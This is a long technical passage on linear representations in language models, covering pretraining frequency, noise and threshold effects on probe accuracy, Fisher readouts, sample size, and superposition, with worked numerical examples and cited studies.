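Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation they fitted one matrix W and one offset b that convert the subject's activation in a middle layer into the final activation from which the model predicts the answer:

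h(answer) ≈ W·h(subject) + b

This is looser than requiring a constant displacement, the special case where W leaves every vector unchanged. They tested the fit by using it to calculate an edit to the subject's activation that should change the answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. A relation counted as nearly perfectly linear if more than 90 per cent of these edits worked.

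"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" counts how often the subject and the answer occurred together in the training data, using eight checkpoints of two OLMo models trained on between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with how successfully edits to the subject's representation changed the model's answer, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the answer. Relations were consistently near-linear once their pairs had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. This held regardless of the stage of training, and relations that passed the threshold early were already linear at that point.

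Linearity and accuracy usually rose together, with some exceptions. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when the prompt included five examples, but only 44 per cent of the edits worked. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Models can evidently answer some questions without a good linear map from subject to answer.

The relationship can also be used in reverse, to estimate how often an answer occurs in a model's training data. A formula fitted to OLMo-7B gave estimates for GPT-J that were within a factor of ten in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for a formula based only on how well the model recalled the facts.

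These results are correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not change how often any pair occurred. Common relations, such as countries and their largest cities, also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Training the same model on corpora that differ only in how often one relation's pairs occur would show whether the threshold is causal.

### Equal accuracy, unequal directions

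Some attributes have much more prominent directions than others, even when a network computes all of them perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to output an easy attribute, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to output both without error on new lists, but the easy attribute accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. Its share of the variance kept growing long after the networks had learned to output it accurately. When the researchers kept only the strongest components of the activations, accuracy on the hard attribute was at chance with fewer than four components.

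Training the hard attribute first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the order of training explains only part of it. The gap disappeared when the researchers also counted the variance due to every pattern of the four relevant inputs. A network can compute the hard attribute in several ways, and much of the variance may represent intermediate results.

Frequency mattered as well. Attributes present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Part of this is simple arithmetic, since an attribute with displacement v that is present in a fraction p of the examples contributes a variance of

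p(1 − p)·|v|²

The variance explained is 0.25·|v|² for the common attribute and 0.09·|v|² for the rare one, so the rare one would explain about a third as much even if both displacements were equally long. The comparison between the easy and hard attributes does not have this problem, because both were present half the time.

The bias toward easy attributes also appeared in transformers, where attributes reported earlier in the output tended to explain more variance. But training with Adam while randomly switching off parts of the network slightly reversed the bias in some cases, and one type of image network was biased toward shape over colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

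A direction with low variance could still affect the network's answers. Adding or subtracting the displacement for either attribute flipped the answer for that attribute and left the other unchanged, and the hard attribute required a smaller displacement. *Representation biases* (2025) concludes that interpretability researchers can readily find the easy attributes, which do affect behaviour, but may miss others unless they know in advance what to look for.

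Training order can itself produce a direction. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers trained an existing language model further in six stages, then compared its average activations for material from each stage. In each of four runs, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training. Two groups of items can therefore differ along a direction just because the model learned one more recently.

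### Displacements that become parallel and then less so

Jiang and colleagues proved where displacements end up after unlimited training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated the path they take. In their example, items have a shape and a colour, and the quantity of interest is the cosine between the circle-to-square displacement for red items and the one for blue items. This cosine depends on ν, the strength of the pattern for the product of the two attributes divided by the strength of the pattern for shape:

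cosine = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

For the "king" and "queen" vectors computed from the co-occurrence table M, where ν is 0.5, the same formula gives the cosine of 0.33.

The inputs and the targets (the outputs that the network should produce) each have a ν of their own. In a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps, whose output weights are always at their best values, training ends at

ν(final) = √(ν(inputs)·ν(targets))

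The displacements therefore end up exactly parallel only if the inputs or the targets have no product pattern. If the value is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.02 for the targets, ν ends at 0.1 and the cosine at 0.82. If the product of the two values is below 1 and the cosine starts below its final value, it rises above that final value and then falls back to it. Smaller initial weights bring the cosine closer to 1 and keep it there longer. Displacements that look perfectly parallel at some checkpoint may therefore become less parallel with further training.

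In experiments with small image networks, smaller initial weights gave a higher peak and more layers gave a higher final cosine, which matched two of the predictions. Yang and colleagues also proved that two common nonlinear functions cannot make displacements more parallel in very wide networks, and generally make them less parallel. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, by removing the nonlinear function from the feed-forward network just before the activations they measured. The displacements became more parallel for all 18 language pairs, and probe accuracy on new cases rose by about one percentage point on average.

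### Where the accounts agree and conflict

| Account | Frequency | Order of learning | Layer | Changed training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word co-occurrence | Attributes that affect many word pairs strongly get clear directions | Strongest patterns first | No prediction | Removing the direct co-occurrences of a few words has little effect |
| Next-token prediction | Ratios between words matter, not raw counts | Displacements align early, then grow longer | Last layer | More varied contexts make displacements more parallel |
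| Fixed linear maps | No prediction | No prediction | Wherever a later component reads through such a map | No prediction |
| Truth shared by neighbouring statements | Rarer falsehoods delay the direction | Facts first, truth later | Where attention has combined subject and answer | Without falsehoods, no direction forms if attention is trained |
| Linear-network dynamics | No direct prediction | The cosine can rise and then fall | Steady change from input to output | Weaker product patterns make displacements more parallel |

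The predictions agree most closely on the order in which directions form. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones, and suggest that language models build their context-dependent computations on these pairwise correlations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a related result in transformers, where the average effect of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Word statistics could thus produce the early directions, and learning to predict text could add others later. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) notes that the truth model extends the same idea to whole statements.

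The frequency threshold is harder to explain with theory. In the theory of Jiang and colleagues, only the ratio between two words' probabilities matters, not their raw counts. A model still needs enough examples to learn that ratio, so the theory is compatible with a threshold, but it doesn't predict a figure of 1,000 or 4,000. The co-occurrence theories also imply that sparse data make directions noisier, but they don't give a number for transformers.

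The evidence conflicts more sharply on what happens when direct co-occurrences are removed from the data. In word vectors, analogies and the order of the months survived the removal of all direct co-occurrences between the words concerned. Merullo and colleagues, however, found a correlation between co-occurrence and linearity in language models. If direct co-occurrence causes the linearity, removing those co-occurrences should seriously weaken it. The co-occurrence count may instead reflect the amount of text about both words. Or a language model may need direct statements to learn which city is the capital of France, but still be able to learn a general direction for capitals from the rest of the vocabulary. One could test this by training a language model on a corpus without any passage that names both a country and its capital.

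The theories also differ about the end of training. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, the displacements for an attribute keep approaching a single direction, while in Yang and colleagues' theory they can become less parallel after a peak. Both results can be mathematically correct because they rest on different losses and different assumptions about the data. Measuring the cosine between matching displacements at successive checkpoints of an open language model would show which description fits better.

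None of the accounts explains why directions are clearest in the middle layers in many of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed. In the linear networks of Yang and colleagues, displacements become either steadily more parallel or steadily less parallel from input to output, so they cannot be most parallel in the middle, and the one-layer truth model has no middle layers.

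## How noise around an offset or a threshold affects separation

Even a constant offset fails to separate two categories if the items vary too much in other ways. A simple model gives the exact error rate and shows why faults in the threshold, the offset and the readout each have a recognisably different effect.

### The error rate of one readout

The formula for the two clouds on graph paper still applies, but it is convenient now to let a be +1 for words that have the attribute and −1 for words that lack it:

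h = b + a·v + ε

The category averages are b + v and b − v, the displacement between them is 2v, and ε is the noise. The readout is then

w·h = w·b + a·(w·v) + w·ε

Let Δ = 2w·v be the distance between the two averages along the readout, and σ the standard deviation of the noise w·ε. With the threshold halfway between the averages, at w·b, a word that has the attribute ends up on the wrong side if the noise lowers its readout by more than Δ/2. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), this happens with probability

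error = Φ(−Δ/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Words that lack the attribute have the same error rate, by symmetry.

Suppose the averages lie at −1 and +1 and σ is 0.5. Then Δ/2σ is 2 and the error is 2.3 per cent. Doubling σ raises the error to 15.9 per cent, and halving it lowers the error to 0.003 per cent. Normal noise has no outer limit, so the two categories always overlap a little and separation is a matter of degree.

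Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, checked how well this describes real activations. They used Llama-3.3-70B and two smaller models, with 24 datasets on truth, gender and general language tasks. Within each category, readout values were largely normally distributed. This is plausible even if single coordinates are not, because a readout adds up thousands of them and their irregularities tend to average out.

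Their measure of success was the ranking score (often abbreviated AUROC), the same chance of ranking a random pair correctly that Ravfogel and colleagues reported for Pythia. The comparison involves the noise of two items, so its standard deviation is σ√2 and the score is

ranking score = Φ(Δ/(σ√2))

The running example has a score of 0.998. Ying and colleagues fitted readouts on one dataset, measured Δ and σ on another, and compared the predicted scores with the actual ones. The results mostly fell on the predicted curve, although the formula has no adjustable parameters. This supports the formula for ordinary error rates, but errors of one in a million depend on the far tails of the noise, where a small departure from the bell curve matters much more.

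### A misplaced threshold and a moving offset

If the threshold is at 0.5 instead of 0, words with the attribute are on average only one standard deviation above it, and 15.9 per cent of them fall below it. Words without the attribute are on average three standard deviations below it, and only 0.1 per cent of them fall above it. The average of the two error rates is 8.0 per cent.

An offset that varies has nearly the same average effect. Texts differ in subject, style and format, and each context may shift all its activations by a different amount. The variance of these shifts adds to the variance of the existing noise. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the readout, the total standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71, and the error is Φ(−1.41), or 7.9 per cent.

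| Case | Error with the attribute | Error without it | Average error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0, fixed offset | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Threshold at 0.5, fixed offset | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% | 0.2% |
| Threshold at 0, offset varies between contexts | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0.2% within a context, 2.3% across contexts |

Two items from the same context share the offset, so subtracting one readout from the other cancels it. The difference averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so only 0.2 per cent of such pairs come out in the wrong order. Results on matched pairs such as "He is the monarch" and "She is the monarch" can therefore look much better than results from the same readout on single sentences.

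The answer depends only on the gap between the readout and the threshold, so a threshold that varied randomly by 0.5 would cause as many errors as the varying offset. A constant shift causes errors almost entirely in one category, and moving the threshold once eliminates them. Random shifts cause errors in both categories and are harder to correct, because that requires knowing the offset in each context.

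The ranking score does not depend on the threshold, so if accuracy falls on new data but the ranking score stays about the same, the direction still works and the threshold is wrong. For example, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a separate readout for compliance in each of 20 domains, using a model with about a billion parameters, and applied each readout to the other 19. The average ranking score barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set to give 5 per cent false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7 per cent in the others, and 26 to 31 per cent in the worst 5 per cent of transfers. In our model, raising the offset by one standard deviation of the noise increases the false-alarm rate from 5 to 26 per cent.

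Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found both kinds of failure in readouts for the truth of medical answers. They rewrote 500 exam questions in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang, and tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A readout fitted to the textbook style lost about 0.10 in ranking score on the other styles, 0.03 on new medical specialties, and 0.21 on questions from a different exam. A uniform shift of the offset cannot lower a ranking score, so on the other exam either the direction or the amount of noise must have changed. The readout's raw scores were also too badly miscalibrated to use as probabilities of being correct.

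### What a constant offset changes

A readout with an adjustable threshold can correct for a constant offset, as the drawing of the two clouds showed, but methods that measure from the origin cannot.

An offset can change the cosine between two category averages. If v is (1, 0) and the offset is (0, 5), the averages are (1, 5) and (−1, 5), and their cosine is 0.92, as if the two categories were nearly the same. Subtracting the offset gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose cosine is −1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the general point that a shift of origin can change the cosines between raw activations but not those between centred ones.

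A readout whose threshold is fixed at zero can sometimes compensate for the offset with different weights, but it makes more errors than one with an adjustable threshold. With an offset of (3, 4), the averages are (4, 4) and (2, 4), and the weights (1, 0) count practically every word as having the attribute. Weights of (0.8, −0.6) avoid this because they are perpendicular to the offset. But they capture only 0.8 of the displacement, so with noise of 0.5 in every direction the error is 5.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the weights (1, 0) and an adjustable threshold. If the offset pointed exactly along v, this method would not work, because weights perpendicular to the offset would capture none of the displacement.

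Language models have shared offsets. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, measured the average cosine between pairs of activations from ordinary text. This average roughly equals the offset's share of an activation's squared length, so it is close to zero when there is no offset. They found an offset at every layer of the four GPT-2 models, substantial offsets in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and a much smaller one in Llama-2. The size of the offset depends heavily on the model, so these figures can't be used to estimate it in current models.

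Their remedy, mean-centring, subtracts the average activation over general text from the average over texts that show the desired property. In GPT-2 XL, they averaged the activations at one of the later layers for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found which words scored highest against each average. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted", science fiction "interstellar" and sports "victorious".

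Jorgensen and colleagues also averaged activations from prompts that demonstrated a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to GPT-J's activations to make the model perform the task. Centring raised the average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent at the best layer. But it did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict where it would help, so removing the offset may not fully explain the improvement. Later work mostly subtracts one category's average from another's, which cancels a shared offset.

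Centring can also create a threshold error. The overall average lies halfway between the categories only if they are equally common. If 10 per cent of the words have the attribute, the average readout in the example is −0.8. Subtracting this average and then using a threshold of zero is the same as using a threshold of −0.8 on the original readouts, which misclassifies 34 per cent of the words that lack the attribute.

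### Rare categories and unequal noise

The halfway point is the best threshold only when the two categories are equally common and equally noisy. At a readout of r, the normal curve centred on +1 is higher than the curve centred on −1 by a factor of exp(2r/σ²). If a fraction p of all items has the attribute, the log-odds that an item with readout r has it are

log-odds = 2r/σ² + ln(p/(1 − p))

The best threshold is where the log-odds are zero:

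r = (σ²/2)·ln((1 − p)/p)

With σ = 1 and p = 10 per cent, this gives a threshold of ½ ln 9, or 1.10. A threshold of 0 would misclassify 15.9 per cent of all items, and 63 per cent of the items it flagged would be false alarms. Raising the threshold to 1.10 reduces these figures to 7.0 and 26 per cent. But the higher threshold misses 54 per cent of the items that have the attribute, because it is slightly above their average of 1. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, a lower threshold is better.

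The category's frequency affects the best threshold less when there is less noise. With σ = 0.5, the best threshold for the same rare category is only 0.27, because a clear readout is usually stronger evidence than the category's frequency. The direction stays the same in either case. A readout fitted to balanced examples can therefore remain useful for a rare attribute, but it needs a new threshold.

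Unequal noise also shifts the best threshold away from the noisier category. If σ is 0.75 for words with the attribute and 0.25 for words without it, the halfway threshold gives an average error of 4.6 per cent, nearly all of it in the noisier category. Moving the threshold to −0.4 reduces the average error to 2.0 per cent.

### When the difference of means is not the best readout

So far we have taken the weights w as given. Pointing them along the difference between the category averages is the best choice only if the noise is equally strong in all directions and uncorrelated between them.

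Suppose that the averages differ by (2, 0), and that the noise has a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The difference of means gives the weights (1, 0), with Δ = 2 and σ = 1, for an error of 15.9 per cent. The second coordinate has the same average in both categories, so it looks useless. But when the noise makes the second coordinate high, it has probably raised the first one as well. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of this shared noise:

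w = (1, −0.8), Δ = 2, σ² = 1 − 2·0.8·0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36

The distance between the averages is unchanged, but σ falls to 0.6 and the error to Φ(−1.67), or 4.8 per cent. The general recipe, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise within the categories. No other readout has a higher ratio of Δ to σ.

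The simplest version of the correction divides each coordinate by its own variance and ignores correlations. It has no effect in the example, where the variances are equal, but it can matter a lot in language models, because a few coordinates often vary far more than the rest. Suppose that the averages differ by 2 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 and by 1 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 50. If we use the difference of means, (2, 1), as the direction, noise in the second coordinate hides the difference in the first, and the error is 48 per cent. Dividing by the variances reduces the error to 2.3 per cent. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that, in a model with such a dominant coordinate, the separation between opposite states, such as high and low wellbeing, collapsed or changed sign over ranges of layers without the division.

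The full correction relies on the correlation staying the same. If the correlation of 0.8 came from the texts used for fitting and is zero in new ones, the weights (1, −0.8) add noise instead of removing it, and the error rises from 4.8 to 22 per cent. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the error is 28 per cent. The plain difference of means has an error of 15.9 per cent in all three cases.

This may be why the simpler readout often does well in practice. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that this readout classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, including on new datasets. Its direction also had more influence on the models' answers. Mishra and colleagues found no loss from using it for medical answers.

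Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, seems to show the opposite. He recorded activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours, such as a preference for immediate rewards, and scaled the readouts so that the category averages lay at −1 and +1, as in our example. For some behaviours, the two categories overlapped heavily along the difference of means but were completely separate along Fisher's direction. However, Braun fitted Fisher's direction to the same 1,000 activations that he then plotted. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a readout can separate 1,000 points under almost any labelling, so the separation is weak evidence unless it also holds on new examples. The overlap along the difference of means is more informative, because that direction is far less able to fit the noise.

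Noise also affects how one should compare two readouts. The ordinary cosine between their weights counts all coordinates equally, including those in which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance of the data, which gives the correlation between the two readouts' values. They used it to compare readouts fitted on two different datasets and predict how well the first readout would rank the second dataset's items. For truth in Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in ranking scores and the ordinary cosine 44 per cent. For general language tasks, the figures were 94 and 6 per cent. The relationship was weaker, at 79 per cent, when the readout from the second dataset was a difference of means. The method requires labelled examples from the new dataset, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for forecasting it.

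The shape of the noise also matters for editing. *Representation Surgery* (2024) shows that adding the difference of means is the smallest edit of its kind that matches the category averages. However, *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that matching categories with different covariances requires a full affine map, which also stretches or rotates the activations.

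### How many examples a direction takes

Researchers have to estimate v from examples, and this adds noise of its own. With n examples per category and noise of σ in each of d coordinates, half the difference between the two sample averages equals v plus an error whose squared length is about

d·σ²/2n

The error points in a random direction, so in a large space it is nearly perpendicular to v. If v has length 1, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is therefore

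cosine = 1/√(1 + d·σ²/2n)

The estimated readout captures only this fraction of the displacement, while the noise along it is still σ. The error rate becomes Φ(−cosine/σ). For 5,000 dimensions and σ = 0.5:

| Examples per category | Cosine with the true direction | Error on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 5.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.94 | 3.0% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.3% |

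This problem does not show up in the examples used for the estimate. With 100 examples per category, the sample averages are about 5.4 apart, although the true averages are only 2 apart, because estimation errors add to the distance. With a distance of 5.4, the error formula predicts less than one mistake in ten million, but the actual error rate is 23 per cent. For this reason, *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) recommends correcting the distance before using it in the formula. Ying and colleagues calculated distances of more than 20 standard deviations along the best readout for every task, which may partly reflect the same inflation.

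Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured the noise around concept directions in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

S = |δ|² / (total variance of one category + total variance of the other)

This counts the noise in all directions, not just along the readout. In the example with 5,000 dimensions it is only 4/2,500, or 0.0016, although the right readout makes just 2.3 per cent errors. A low S therefore doesn't mean that the categories overlap. It means that their direction is hard to find, as one can see by rewriting the cosine:

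cosine = 1/√(1 + 1/(n·S))

In simulations where they knew the true direction, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a rank correlation of 0.91 between S and this cosine, roughly as the formula implies. More surprisingly, in real models S had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, meaning how strongly adding the estimated direction shifted the model's preference between two answers. The correlation was still 0.74 after they allowed for differences between layers or between datasets.

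Their suggestion that steering fails when the estimated direction is inaccurate is doubtful as a complete explanation, given Braun's results. For most of his 36 behaviours, a direction estimated from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one estimated from 500. The smaller sample was part of the larger one, which raises the cosine, but by the arithmetic above the cosine with the true direction would still be about 0.93. Braun used 250 pairs for steering, and for some behaviours about half of the answers still moved the wrong way. More pairs would hardly have helped with those behaviours. He concludes that a single direction approximates them poorly.

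His directions also stabilized with far fewer examples than in the table, where 100 examples give a cosine of only 0.37. One reason is that both members of a pair contained the same question, so everything specific to the question cancelled out. Another is that real noise is not spread evenly across the available dimensions.

### The signal-to-noise theory and its "bias"

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out the effect of uneven noise for a learner that sees only a few examples. The learner averages m examples of each category and assigns a new item to the nearer average. This is the same as using the difference of the sample averages as the readout and their midpoint as the threshold. For items of category A, compared with category B, the error rate is Φ(−SNR), with

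SNR = ½·[s² + (R_B²/R_A² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D·m) + o_B/m + o_A)

R_A and R_B are the typical spreads of the two categories, and the signal s is the distance between their true averages in units of R_A. D is the effective number of dimensions of the noise in A. The overlaps o_A and o_B measure how much of each category's noise lies along the line between the averages. With unlimited examples, only s and o_A remain, and the SNR becomes Δ/2σ. The learner never corrects for the covariance, so some error remains in this limit even if another readout could separate the categories perfectly.

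The term 1/(D·m) shows that high dimensionality does not in itself worsen separation. It did so in the table because each added dimension also added noise. When the total noise is fixed, spreading it over more dimensions leaves less of it along any one readout. If the same total noise were confined to 500 of the 5,000 dimensions, including the one along v, the error with 100 examples would be 41 per cent instead of 23.

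Sorscher and colleagues call the term (R_B²/R_A² − 1)/m the "bias". It is a threshold error that results from having few examples, not the offset or an implicit preference of gradient descent. Noise in each sample average places it further from new items than the true average would be. The effect is larger for the more variable category, so the learner assigns too many items to the less variable one.

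In the case with 5,000 dimensions and 100 examples, if σ is 0.5 for words with the attribute and 0.4 for the others, the learner misclassifies 54 per cent of the words with the attribute, which is worse than guessing, but only 1.6 per cent of the others. Sorscher and colleagues found this asymmetry in an image-recognition network. After seeing one picture of each of two flowers, the learner recognised 87 per cent of prairie gentians but only 44 per cent of plumbagos.

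Across all pairs of 1,000 categories that the network had not been trained on, accuracy averaged 92.0 per cent with one picture per category and 98.6 per cent with five. The formula closely predicted the errors, both for the network and for recordings from 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, where accuracy was 84 per cent with five examples. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (2025) applied the theory to people. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2026) gives a formula for learners that face several related tasks, which favours representing independent variables along uncorrelated directions. The 2022 tests all used images, but the theory's mathematics is not restricted to vision because it needs only the averages and spreads of the categories.

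More examples reduce the bias in proportion to 1/m, but moving the threshold can lower the error with less data. In the example with unequal noise, the average error is 28 per cent with the threshold at the midpoint. Moving the threshold while keeping the same estimated direction would reduce the error to about 19 per cent. A modest number of labelled words, kept out of the two averages, is enough to find the better threshold, because this requires estimating only one number rather than the 5,000 that make up a direction.

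## Noise from other concepts that share the same space

Some of the noise in a readout comes from the other concepts in the text. A sentence about a hospital in Paris in winter contains many concepts, and the readout for each one is slightly affected by the others. Making all the concept directions perpendicular to one another would prevent this, but a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 such directions.

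Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" for the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions, and "interference" for the resulting noise. In their 2022 experiments, small networks learned superposition when each concept was rarely active.

### Room for directions that are almost perpendicular

In a plane, three unit vectors at equal angles have dot products of −0.5 with each other. A space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two vectors have d coordinates, each either 1/√d or −1/√d, with the signs chosen by coin toss. Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is a sum of d terms, each 1/d or −1/d, most of which cancel. The standard deviation of this sum is 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. At that size, the angle between two random directions is usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

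Large overlaps are so rare that a huge set of vectors can avoid them altogether. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses a standard bound, by which two such vectors overlap by more than μ with a probability of at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Since m vectors form about m²/2 pairs, a set with no overlap above μ must exist as long as

m ≤ exp(dμ²/4)

In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, and 10 billion with overlaps of at most 0.15.

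Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated how much overlap real models tolerate from the cosines between the input vectors of tokens in dozens of open models. The estimate is the average cosine plus two standard deviations. It was below 0.1 in one group of mostly larger models and above 0.2 in another group of mostly smaller ones. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it would be 0.03. Guha hypothesizes that the estimate also applies to concept directions. The number of available directions depends so strongly on the tolerated overlap that a small error in the estimate changes that number by orders of magnitude.

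### What one readout picks up

Suppose that a text activates k concepts, each with strength 1, and that their directions are random vectors of length 1. If we use a concept's own direction v as its readout, the result is

v·h = (strength of the concept) + (sum of v·v′ over the other active concepts)

The interference is the sum of k independent terms, each with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Their variances add up to k/d, so the standard deviation of the interference is √(k/d).

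With 100 other active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the noise is 10/64, or about 0.16. The readout averages 0 when a concept is absent and 1 when it is present, so we can put the threshold at 0.5. That is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and by the normal error formula an absent concept has a 0.07 per cent chance of exceeding it. The table is for a model that stores 100,000 concepts besides the active ones.

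| Active concepts | Standard deviation of interference | Error rate | Absent concepts wrongly detected | Present concepts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | about 70 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | about 1,200 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | about 5,500 | 22 |

The errors increase much faster than the number of active concepts, because the threshold moves from the far tail of the bell curve towards its middle. With 100 active concepts, even an error rate of 0.07 per cent makes about 40 per cent of the detections false. A higher threshold is better because each concept is rare. A threshold of 0.67 would give about one false detection and two misses per text.

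*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of these readouts for random directions. For a fixed activation length, the readouts of absent concepts are independent normal variables, so the bell-curve calculation is sound. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) reports simulations with up to 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, in which a normal approximation also predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

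Interference adds to any other noise. Unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the readout would raise the error rate for 100 active concepts from 0.07 to 0.35 per cent.

The rescaling step between layers makes it harder to choose a threshold. Vompa notes that rescaling every activation to a length of √d leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. After rescaling, the interference always has a standard deviation of about 1, but the average readout of a present concept is √(d/k), which is 6.4 with 100 active concepts and 3.2 with 400. A fixed threshold of 3.2, halfway between 0 and 6.4, would therefore miss half of the present concepts when 400 are active.

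### A threshold as a filter

A network can remove most of the interference with a negative bias and a ReLU, the usual name for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a network compresses a list of concept strengths x into a shorter vector and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, and recovered strengths = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the concept directions, and b contains one bias per concept. With five concepts and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important concepts if all five were active most of the time. If they were rarely active, it learned to store all five in directions that form a pentagon.

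In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, a single active concept of strength 1 gives the readouts 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero without changing the correct readout. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two small positive values, but it would reduce the correct readout from 1 to 0.69. Training produced a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer direction vectors, which compensate for this reduction.

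Longer vectors restore concepts that are fully present, not those that are weakly present. With 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, a bias of −0.5 and a doubling of whatever passes have these effects:

| True strength | Chance of passing the filter | Output if there were no interference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 0.6 |
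| 1 | 99.93% | 1 |

Concepts below half strength mostly disappear, and a concept at 0.6 comes out at a third of its true value. The doubling also applies to the interference in the readouts that pass, so the output for a fully present concept is 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.31. A smaller bias would preserve more of the weak concepts but let more noise through.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often concepts are active together. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two concepts share a single dimension, stored as h = x₁ − x₂. Applying a ReLU to h recovers the first concept and applying it to −h recovers the second, except when both are active and cancel. If each is active in 5 per cent of texts, independently of the other, both are active in only 0.25 per cent. The total squared error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a network that stores one concept perfectly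 and always outputs zero for the other. Without the ReLU, even the best linear readout explains only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are, so purely linear networks gain nothing from superposition in the toy model.

### Storing concepts and reading them

So far the active concepts have been chosen at random. Readouts that must work for every possible selection need many more dimensions. Out of 100,000 random directions, the eight that overlap most with a given readout have an average overlap of about 0.06. If these eight concepts are active together, their interference adds up to 0.5 and reaches the threshold, whereas 100 randomly chosen concepts would reach it in only 0.07 per cent of cases. The sum of k overlaps grows as √k when their signs are random, but as k when they all have the same sign.

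*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* makes the strict requirement precise. Activations are sums of concept directions with strengths between −1 and 1, at most k of m concepts are active, and every readout must be within a tolerance ε of the true strength for every such combination. Using the same random directions for storage and readout, one can achieve this by keeping all overlaps below ε/k, since k of them then add up to less than ε. The required number of dimensions is of the order of k²·log m. The harder result is a lower bound of the order of

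(k²/log k)·log(m/k)

No arrangement of linear readouts can do much better than a random one, even if their weights differ from the storage directions. The proof shows that with fewer dimensions, some readout must overlap substantially with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so a text with those k concepts pushes the readout past its tolerance.

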